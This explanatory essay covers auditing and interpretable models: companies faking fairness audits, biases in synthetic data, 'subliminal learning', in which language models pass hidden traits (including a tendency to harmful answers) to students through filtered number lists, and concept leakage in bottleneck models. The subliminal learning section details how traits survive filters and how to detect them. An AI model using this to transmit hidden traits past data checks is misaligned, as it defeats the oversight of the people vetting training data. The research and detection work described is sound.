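The method performs worst on the hate-speech data, where the group is small (8 percent of cases) and the gap is less than a point, so the company has to alter very few answers. The improvement also depends on the company being cautious. In these calculations, the company removes its whole gap instead of half so that it can be confident of passing with a random sample of questions. A company willing to accept an even chance of passing could alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it.

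A company can also answer every question honestly and change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. Let *N* be the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, *B* the number of people the auditor checks, and *s* the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the gap can grow after the audit by at least

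(*N* − *B*) / *s*.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and half of each group is approved. The company could widen the gap by approving the 500 refused people in one group and refusing the 500 approved people in the other, so *N* is 1,000. If the auditor checks 200 people, the company can still introduce a gap of 80 points without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. This assumes the model is flexible enough to give any person any answer. In experiments with real classifiers, the gaps grew by less, but larger audits still did not remove the problem.

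All of these defences also rely on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers companies that act through a colluding one.

### When the fairer student makes the decisions

Suppose the lender retires the network and uses the surrogate with no approval gap as its scorecard. The 40 people in group B whom the network rejected but the scorecard approves now get loans, and the lender approves 60 percent of both groups. The scorecard misrepresented the network, but it accurately represents the lender's decisions now that the lender uses it to make them. In their 2025 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note the irony that finding the best way to fake fairness is the same mathematical problem as finding the best way to repair an unfair model.

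The audit's fairness result holds only if the lender uses the scorecard that the auditor measured, applies it to similar applicants, and doesn't let staff override it. This is easier to check with a published scorecard than with a network. The lender can't change the scores of people outside the audit without changing the points, and any applicant can add up their own points and compare the result with the decision.

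Demographic parity also doesn't show whether the 40 new borrowers can repay. It compares only approvals, so the lender can measure it for everyone who applies. Equal opportunity, one of the measures in the 2021 experiments, compares approval rates among people who would repay, and nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender used the network's predictions in place of the missing outcomes, and treated everyone the network refused as a defaulter, the network would appear to approve every good borrower in both groups. The scorecard would appear to approve no defaulters in group A and a third of those in group B, so judged against the network's predictions, the scorecard would look biased and the network perfectly fair.

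## Can synthetic data carry traits that nobody can see in it?

The lender's network labels real applicants who were refused. A synthetic data generator (a model that learns from the real records) creates the applicants as well as their labels, so its assumptions can affect every relationship between the columns.

### How a generator's assumptions become facts

The Gaussian copula is a common generator with simple assumptions. As *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) describes it, the method measures the rank correlation between every pair of columns, draws random numbers with the same correlations, and converts them into values that follow each column's real distribution. Each column looks right on its own, but the method uses only one number to describe the relationship between any two columns. Suppose debt is risky for applicants with irregular incomes and harmless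 for everyone else. In the synthetic data, debt will look moderately risky for both groups, and a decision tree fitted to that data will find almost no trace of the difference.

The method also makes extremes nearly independent. With a correlation of 0.5, an applicant in the top 5 percent for debt has a 24 percent chance of being in the top 5 percent for missed payments. For the top 1 percent the chance is 13 percent, and for the top 0.1 percent it is about 5 percent. If real borrowers with extreme debts usually miss payments too, the synthetic data won't show that pattern.

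Neural generators have a different problem with extreme values. Most of them turn normally distributed noise into rows, using functions that can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor. Normal noise almost never falls more than five standard deviations from its mean, so very large outputs are just as rare. According to *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026), such networks can't reproduce heavy-tailed data, such as insurance claims, without special components. A linear regression on the raw amounts has no protection from this problem, while a scorecard is partly protected because it puts everyone above its highest threshold in the same bin.

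Rare groups are the hardest to check. Tao, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* that synthetic data can be almost indistinguishable from real data overall and still contain a false effect. Their example is a medical treatment that few people receive, but the same can happen with a small postal area. Suppose 0.5 percent of applicants live in area C, and the real default risk is 10 percent everywhere. The generator gives applicants in area C a risk of 30 percent and gets everything else right. This adds about 100 defaults among 100,000 synthetic applicants. No event's probability differs between the real and synthetic data by more than 0.1 percentage points, yet a scorecard fitted to the synthetic rows deducts about 39 points for living in area C.

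A generator can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the lender has 40 real borrowers in an area and 8 of them defaulted. The default rate of 20 percent has a standard error of about 6 points. If a generator learns from those 40 people and produces records for 4,000 more, the same rate appears to have a standard error of 0.6 points. Statisticians have a remedy that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1993 proposal to release synthetic records in place of confidential ones. The analyst fits the model to several synthetic data sets and uses the differences between the results to widen the margin of error. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that the rules for doing this are valid only if the generator and the analyst's model both meet their assumptions.

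Training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data can show how much the choice of generator matters. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) did this for SCORE-2, a European estimate of cardiovascular risk, using records with missing values. Both measures in the table are errors, so lower is better, and the log-score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A vine copula links pairs of columns with curves of different shapes. CTGAN trains one neural network to generate rows and another to distinguish them from real ones.

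| Training data | CRPS | Log-score |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.340 | 0.781 |
| Vine copula | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.358 | 0.926 |
| CTGAN | 0.550 | 1.26 |

The vine copula was nearly as good as real data, while CTGAN raised the first error by more than 60 percent. CTGAN also did worst in a comparison by Tao and colleagues, who generated 100 synthetic data sets with each of three generators and estimated a treatment effect from each data set. Even the best of the three, a diffusion model, shifted the estimate systematically.

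A student model can predict well while relying on the wrong inputs. *K-IPO* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on synthetic data ranked their inputs differently from models trained on real data. Results that are good on average can also be poor for some groups. *MedEqualizer* (2025) applied three generators to the same intensive-care records. CTGAN produced too few surviving white patients, especially older women. Another generator got their numbers almost right, and the third produced enough or too many.

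A generator that makes none of these mistakes will still copy the faults in the records. *Memisis* (2026) tested six generators on psychiatric data in which Black men were more likely than white men to be wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia. The difference persisted with all six, and the generator that best matched the original data preserved it closely. Adding rows for under-represented groups does not reliably fix such problems either. When *SynthCraft* did this for ethnic groups in an American health survey, models that predicted heart attacks became less accurate overall and within the groups, regardless of the generator used. The models trained on real data were already accurate and consistent across groups, so there was little to improve.

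### A love of owls in lists of numbers

All of these distortions are in the columns, so an analyst with enough real records could compare default rates by postal area and find the false effect in area C. However, language models can also pass on traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls much more often than before the training.

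The researchers trained another student on lists from a teacher with no such instruction, to check that training on numbers didn't cause this by itself. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step maths solutions. A teacher that tended to give harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

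Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed any references to owls by reading many of the lists and asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. They got stronger evidence against a missed reference by changing the student model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had meant "owl", the Qwen students should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both started from the same partly trained model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, states that the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

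### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the result. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small training step, which moves its weights by Δ. For some input *x*, let *J* be the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's output on *x* then differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights move by

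student's step = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is a positive step size. Multiplying by Δ gives the extent to which the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (student's step) = *η* |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Since Δ was the direction that strengthened the trait fastest, the student's step can't weaken the trait, at least to first order (for steps small enough to ignore curvature). The result holds for any input, including lists of numbers or random noise. The student's step is zero only if training left the teacher's output on *x* unchanged.

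A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates this. Its liking for owls is *u* + *v*, its numerical output is *u*, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.2 and its numerical output becomes 0.1. A student trained only to match that number raises *u* to 0.1, which also raises its liking for owls to 0.1. If the numerical output were −*u*, the teacher's number would be −0.1, and the student would still raise *u* to match it. But if the student's liking for owls were *v* − *u*, copying the number 0.1 would make it like owls less. In a neural network, the starting weights determine how different outputs are linked, which is why the theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights.

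The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the whole process in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and the student then learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit, but it classified 55 percent of digits correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10 percent of digits.

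In similar experiments, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect required the student to share the teacher's starting weights. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that the whole network need not match. Its students had random hidden layers, or even a different architecture, and shared with the teacher only the final layers, which turn the network's internal values into outputs. They still learned to recognise digits if they had enough spare outputs to copy, but giving a student a new final layer for the digits reduced it to guessing. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that preferences for single words can pass between language models without a shared start, because separately trained models arrange their vocabularies in similar ways.

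### Is the effect a quirk of cheap training?

Most experiments on open language models train the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which uses far fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables, and the rank is their width. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of the 16 million adjusted in full training.

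Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full training. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for a love of cats and at rank 64 for a love of eagles. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that prompt and 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is fragile.

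In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced part of this result to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained.

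Full training did transfer the preference with 500,000 different lists, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer under full training, from teachers whose internal activity the researchers had altered directly. The system prompt may still matter as much as Nief and colleagues say, because Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing.

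A low rank is a form of regularisation, which is any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely. Other forms had the same effect. High-rank students acquired the preference when training penalised large weight changes or used more lists, though repeating the same 10,000 lists forty times was no substitute for new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student can't memorise each list, so it learns a simple change that explains them all, and a preference for cats is one such change. They haven't proved this, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer.

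The same lists left one student almost unchanged but gave another a strong preference, so someone checking synthetic data can't call it safe without knowing how the student will be trained. These traits are also all very simple, and it is unclear how well the results apply to something like a lending policy.

### Finding the trait in the data

People can't see the trait by reading the lists, but some statistical methods can recover it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that infers the teacher's instruction from the data. The method recovered an approximate version of the instruction even from data that barely changed the students trained on it, including two Llama 3 models. The information was evidently in the data, even though those students didn't learn it.

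When the training data consists of ordinary written answers instead of numbers, a preference can pass between different families of models even after filters have removed every explicit mention of it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for what remained in the filtered answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They then averaged these differences over the whole data set and found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to the average.

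When the comparison model was an unbiased copy of the teacher, a term related to the bias appeared for 97 percent of the biases that were present and 7 percent of those that weren't. With other models as the comparison, the rates were 57 and 11 percent. The terms often identify a topic but not the exact bias. For a data set biased towards Catholicism, they included "spirituality" and "religion". They also don't show whether the bias is for or against something. The test was favourable in one respect, because each data set came entirely from a teacher with one bias, whereas a real data set might mix several sources.

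This method relies on traces of meaning in the text, so it may not work on lists of numbers. For those, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that examining how the data would change a student's weights is more promising.

### What a scorecard or a tree can inherit

*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear classifier trained on a linear teacher's outputs exactly recovers the teacher's weights once it has at least as many training cases as input variables. The cases need not resemble real ones. Suppose a secret scorecard gives 4 points for each year at the same address and deducts 20 for living in area B. Someone uses it to score two impossible residents of area B, one who has lived there for 1,000 years and one for −7 years. The scores are 3,980 and −48. Neither looks like a penalty for living in area B, but the only weights that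 fit both are 4 points a year and −20 for area B.

Anyone can read the penalty in the student scorecard, even though it was invisible in the data. This is the main difference from the owl experiments, where the trait was hidden in the data and the student's weights were unreadable too. A reader may still not know why the penalty is there, and if the scorecard has no column for postal area, the penalty may appear under a correlated input, such as house value.

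A linear student learns only the part of its teacher's weights that the training cases determine, and when there are fewer cases than inputs, they can't determine all of the weights. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends this result to a student with any starting weights and shows that the part the data doesn't determine keeps its starting value. If every synthetic applicant lived in area A, a student that started with zero weights would have no penalty for area B.

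If the teacher is a neural network, the choice of synthetic applicants also affects which of its errors the scorecard inherits. The earlier network added 6 percentage points of risk only for people in area B with short credit histories. When half of the applicants in each area had short histories, the additive student added 3 points for everyone in area B. If a generator raises that share to 90 percent in both areas, the student adds 5.4 points, even though the network and its label for any given applicant are unchanged.

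In neural networks, the effect depends on weights that serve several outputs at once, as *u* did in the model with two weights. In the derivation by Li and colleagues, two outputs with separate final weights influence each other only through the hidden layers they share. A scorecard has no hidden layers and only one output, so training it to predict defaults can't make it predict anything else. The starting point doesn't matter either if the data determines the weights, because the fit then has a single best solution. The findings on regularisation therefore don't imply that readable models are especially vulnerable, even though a short scorecard is about as restricted as a model can be.

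The theorem doesn't cover decision trees, which have no starting weights and don't learn by small steps. A tree trained on synthetic applicants can pick up a teacher's trait only as a test on an input or as the answer at a leaf. A reader can see both, but could easily miss one odd leaf among the 2,279 in a tree the size of the largest born-again tree.

These conclusions about readable students rest on mathematics. The studies of subliminal learning above used only neural networks as students, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether a tree, a rule list or a scorecard can acquire a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a readable model that gets its inputs from a neural network, because a trait can settle in that network's hidden layers.

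## What if an opaque model supplies the concepts or features?

When a neural network supplies a scorecard's inputs, people can see how the scorecard uses those inputs but not how the network produced them. Anyone can see that the scorecard awards 20 points for stable employment, but the network determines who counts as stably employed. Its criteria may differ from what the reader means by stable employment, or it may have picked up a hidden trait from its own training data, and the scorecard wouldn't reveal either problem.

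Researchers have studied this arrangement most closely in image recognition, where they call the readable inputs concepts.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model scores a set of named concepts, then uses a readable layer to make a prediction from those scores. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. *What's in the Bottle?*, a 2026 survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, describes the concepts as "ideally human-understandable".

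To build such a model for recognising birds, an engineer starts with a vocabulary of concepts, such as "black wing" and "yellow breast", and photographs in which people have marked each concept as present or absent. A neural network, the concept extractor, learns to predict these marks from the pixels. The engineer then usually freezes the extractor, runs it on the training photographs, and fits a linear layer that turns its concept scores into a score for each species.

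Suppose that, for one species, the linear layer gives black wings a weight of 2, a yellow breast 3 and a striped back −1. The extractor scores a new photograph 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on these concepts, so the species' total is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.1 = 4.1. A birdwatcher who sees that the breast is white can set the yellow-breast score to 0, and the total falls to 1.7. Researchers call this an intervention, and it is a main attraction of the design.

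A reader can follow every step from the concepts to the species in the transparent linear layer, but none from the pixels to the concepts in the opaque extractor. The explanation is therefore accurate only to the extent that each score measures the concept it is named after.

### Letting a machine label the concepts

Marking concepts by hand takes a lot of work. A standard set of bird photographs has 4,800 training images and 112 concepts, so it needs more than half a million marks. Many researchers now get these marks from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images together with text.

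Some methods use CLIP, which converts an image and a phrase into embeddings, and use the similarity between the embeddings as the concept score. Others ask a model such as LLaVA a yes-or-no question about each concept, or use Grounding DINO, which also draws a box around anything it detects.

The opaque model's role depends on the design. In a label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), the extractor learns to reproduce CLIP's scores, so CLIP is a teacher in the usual sense. LaBo, short for "language in a bottle", passes CLIP's scores for each new image straight to the linear layer instead of training its own extractor, so CLIP remains part of every prediction.

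A language model often writes the vocabulary too. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, list odd entries from published vocabularies for bird photographs, including "a loud, harsh cry", "a trackpad or mouse" and a Mohs hardness of 10, which is a property of minerals. CLIP will compute a similarity between a photograph and any phrase, even one that describes a sound, and the linear layer can give that similarity a weight. A reader would then wrongly think that the model identifies the bird partly by its cry.

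### How a concept score can carry something else

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. This is easy to miss because it often improves the model's predictions.

Suppose that CLIP's embedding of a portrait contained just two numbers, *g* for how masculine the face looks and *h* for the hairstyle. The score for "necktie" happens to be *g* + *h*, and the score for "bangs" is *h*. A linear layer trained to predict gender can give neckties a weight of 1 and bangs a weight of −1:

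(*g* + *h*) − *h* = *g*.

The prediction depends only on the face and works just as well on portraits without neckties. But someone reading the weights would conclude that the model predicts gender from neckties and bangs.

The same thing can happen with real embeddings. Write *z* for the embedding, *A* for the table of numbers that turns it into concept scores, and *w* for the readable weights. If *A* is linear, as in the LF-CBM that Debole and colleagues tested, the prediction is

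*w*ᵀ(*Az*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*z*,

so the two layers together amount to one linear model of the embedding. CLIP's embedding had 768 numbers. With 768 linearly independent concepts and no limit on the weights, the readable layer could reproduce any linear classifier of the embedding, whatever names the concepts had. Fewer concepts, or a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, leave less room for this. Published bird vocabularies range from 112 concepts to more than 2,000.

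*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this the linearity problem and proposes a non-linear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, so that a model can no longer reach high accuracy with irrelevant concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that concept bottleneck models often perform significantly worse than opaque models once researchers control for leakage. Some of the accuracy reported for concept bottleneck models must therefore have come from information outside the named concepts.

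De Santis and colleagues' own remedy is to extract concepts that a black-box image model has already learned. They then use a multimodal language model to name the concepts and label a subset of the images. This predicts better than earlier designs that use equally few concepts per decision, but it relies on further opaque models, one for the concepts and another for their names.

### Expert labels against machine labels

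Most work on machine-labelled concepts reports only how accurate the final predictions are. Debole and colleagues checked the concepts themselves, using three data sets that people had already labelled with concepts. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape, and the task is to say whether a scene includes a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. CUB is the set of bird photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species. Every model was given the human vocabulary of concepts.

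The researchers first compared the machines' labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of a machine's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of the concepts actually present that the machine labels "present".

| Annotator | Shapes3d: precision / recall (%) | CelebA: precision / recall (%) | CUB: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
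| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Results were worst on the simplest pictures, the computer-drawn scenes of Shapes3d. LLaVA's positive labels were right about as often as random guesses, which would be right about 14 percent of the time because only that share of the concepts is present in a typical scene. Concepts such as a red wall are surely not too hard for these models to recognize. Debole and colleagues suspect that the scenes are too unlike the models' training images.

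They then trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. In the CelebA results below, the label score is F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The concept score measures how well the model's scores separate images with a concept from images without it.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Label score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
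| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Naïve | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

LF-CBM has the best label score in the table, but its concepts are far less accurate than the standard model's. An engineer who looked only at the label score would choose LF-CBM, and would then give people explanations that are often wrong about who is smiling, even though they refer to concepts such as smiles and eyeglasses.

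The figure of 0.41 looks even worse than it is. Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, so 0.41 would be worse than chance. But a later paper by the same group reports AUCs of 0.68 for LF-CBM and 0.93 for the standard model, apparently for the same models and data. The earlier figures look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores roughly the share of images that have the concept, which averages 22 percent in CelebA. Either way, LF-CBM's concepts are better than chance, and both papers rank the four models they share in the same order.

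### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They train a simple classifier on the true values of the first *i* concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If *T*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ are the two classifiers' F1 scores, then

leakage = Σ max(*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ, 0) / Σ (1 − *T*ᵢ),

where the sums run from one concept to all of them. If the true values gave 0.6 at every step and the model's scores gave 0.8, leakage would be 0.5, because the scores would close half the distance to a perfect prediction. Accurate scores can't beat the true values in this way unless they contain something extra.

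People's labels don't prevent leakage. The standard model scored 0.41 on CelebA, about the same as LaBo. LLaVA's score of 0.99 means that even the concepts least related to gender were enough to predict it almost perfectly. The prompt may be part of the reason. The version that Debole and colleagues print gives LLaVA the class of the image before the question about the concept. If the prompt included whether a portrait was of a man or a woman, LLaVA could answer a question about moustaches without using the image, and its answers would encode the label that the concepts were supposed to predict.

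In the journal version of the study, by Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), the score for "green object" in the models that used CLIP also responded to green floors and walls, for example. In the model trained on LLaVA's answers, the score for "wearing lipstick" also reflected arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Across 75 trained models, those that predicted labels better tended to have more leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. This doesn't prove that leakage caused the better predictions, because a model that predicts badly can hardly score high on the leakage measure. The correlation was very strong within the bird data set and absent within the other two.

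Machine labels did work well for the birds. VLG-CBM, trained on Grounding DINO's labels, had a concept score of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the standard model and 0.25 for both models based on CLIP. Its leakage was only 0.02, and its label score was 0.60, somewhat below the standard model's 0.69. But nobody could have known from the label scores that machine labelling would succeed on birds and fail on faces, so human labels were needed to find out.

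### Random errors and consistent ones

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a fixed share of the concept labels in the bird data before training. Models trained on these labels predicted badly, which would at least warn their builders.

| Labels flipped (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 74.3 |
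| 20 | 91.6 | 50.4 |
| 40 | 85.4 | 4.0 |

A concept accuracy of 85.4 percent is only slightly better than the roughly 80 percent a model would get by always predicting "absent", because only about a fifth of the concepts are present in a typical photograph. The model trained on clean labels got about 4 of the 112 concepts wrong for the average bird, compared with about 16 for the model trained on the noisiest labels.

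The damage was also uneven. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell to 39.6 percent for about 23 percent of the concepts but stayed above 98 percent for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among those that lost the most accuracy.

Interventions could not fully repair such a model. When Park and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8 percent of the birds, but the one trained with 40 percent noise identified only 53.1 percent. The bad labels had distorted the readable weights as well as the scores. Some informative concepts had lost most of their weight, and irrelevant ones had gained weight.

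Vision-language models make consistent errors, unlike the random ones above. A model that mistakes green walls for green objects does so every time, so the linear layer can learn to use the mistake. That's why Debole's machine-labelled models could predict gender almost perfectly from poor concepts, while Park's noisiest model could hardly recognise a bird. Consistent errors are worse for someone who has to rely on the explanation, because the usual test of a model doesn't reveal them.

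### What a few hundred expert labels can do

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tried to repair machine-made concepts with a small number of expert labels. They kept the vision-language model's embeddings but ignored its predictions of which concepts an image contains. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a case from similar known cases, to extend the experts' labels to images with similar embeddings. The method also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so the researchers could ask the experts about the concepts whose predictions were most uncertain.

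The experts' labels amounted to 340 fully labelled images per data set, or between 0.7 and 7 percent of the training images. The table gives AUCs for the concepts, where 0.5 is chance performance. It includes a fourth data set, of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. The ranges cover two sources of embeddings.

| Data set | Best machine-labelled model | Standard model, 340 images | Gaussian process, 340 images | Standard model, all images |
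|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.93 |
| CUB | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.91 |

The skin lesion result is the most worrying for machine labelling. The three machine-labelled models scored between 0.50 and 0.57, so a doctor who read "melanoma" in one of their explanations would learn almost nothing about the lesion.

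Most of the improvement comes from the expert labels. On three of the four data sets, a standard model trained on only 340 labelled images had better concepts than models with machine labels for every training image. The Gaussian process added very little on CelebA. It was more useful for birds and skin lesions, and its probabilities were also much more trustworthy. When it gave a concept a probability of 80 percent, the concept was present in roughly 80 percent of cases, which was not true of the other models compared.

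The repaired model still depends on an opaque one to determine which images are similar. But its concepts now get their meaning from people, and anyone can set aside some of the expert labels and check the concepts against them.

### A language model built on 33,000 concepts

Checking is much harder when there are thousands of concepts and no existing human labels. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its output through a layer of named concepts. Like other language models, it gives every possible token (a word or part of a word) a score before choosing one. In Steerling-8B, the score of token *y* is a sum,

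score(*y*) = Σ *φ*(concept, *y*) + *ρ*(*y*),

where *φ* is the contribution of one concept and *ρ* is a residual that no concept accounts for. Besides the named concepts, the layer has unnamed ones that the model discovers during training. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

By the company's own measurements, the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also reports that as models get larger, the penalty for adding the concept layer does not grow and the company's measures of interpretability improve, including how accurately the model predicts concepts. The company's automated labelling system produces the concept labels, so higher accuracy largely means closer agreement with that system.

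The labelling system, Atlas, annotated a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts. (Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then another 150 billion.) Atlas works in three stages.

Guide Labs began with a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. An open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, then gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for its subject, purpose, tone and so on. Guide Labs chose Mistral mainly because it kept to the required format, since even a 1 percent failure rate would have produced nearly half a million unusable annotations. The model produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

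Atlas then turns the tags into concepts. An embedding model places similar tags close together, and a clustering method groups them. A language model rates each group's coherence. Atlas discards the low-rated groups, names the rest and merges near-duplicates. Each resulting concept has a label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words.

In the last stage, Guide Labs trains a smaller model to assign these concepts to any text, then runs it over the whole corpus. At 150 to 256 tokens a passage, the corpus has 6 to 10 billion passages, too many for people to check.

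Steerling-8B's named concepts therefore come from a chain of opaque models. Some of these concepts are fairly objective, since most people would agree on whether a passage is about Pokémon. But Mistral also labelled passages "neutral" or "casual" in tone, and people can disagree about what counts as neutral. If such a label becomes a concept, its meaning depends on how Mistral applied the label across millions of passages.

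### What Guide Labs checked

For the first stage, Guide Labs had a language model rate more than 21 million pairs of tags and passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.62, and 97.5 percent of the tags scored at least 2. The company counts a score of 2 or higher as a success because the tag is at least minimally present. Three people also rated the tags for 50 passages. On matched samples, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the company considers its figures conservative.

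These ratings cover only the tags that Mistral assigned, so they can't show which ideas it missed. Guide Labs considers a missing idea more damaging at this stage than a redundant one, because later stages can't recover it.

Guide Labs also acknowledges the limits of having one language model grade another. A language model can write a fluent name for a group of documents that have nothing in common, and a person may accept that name as reasonable without asking whether they would have chosen it. The company therefore ran a separate two-phase human study to test whether people recognise the concepts independently and how their names for the concepts compare with the model's.

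This is a better test than asking people whether a name sounds right. But a good name doesn't guarantee that Atlas applies the concept to the right passages, or that the matching part of Steerling-8B represents only that concept. The concepts in Debole's models also had good names, because people wrote them.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Guide Labs distinguishes causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes what a variable does inside the model. The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output, the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the variable, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in training. An explanation is semantically faithful if the human description of the variable is accurate and the described variables account for enough of the output.

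Guide Labs gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If the concept contributes 0.8 to a token's score, removing it lowers the score by 0.8, as the explanation predicts. The explanation is causally faithful, but it's misleading because part of the 0.8 comes from gender. The company classes such leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness.

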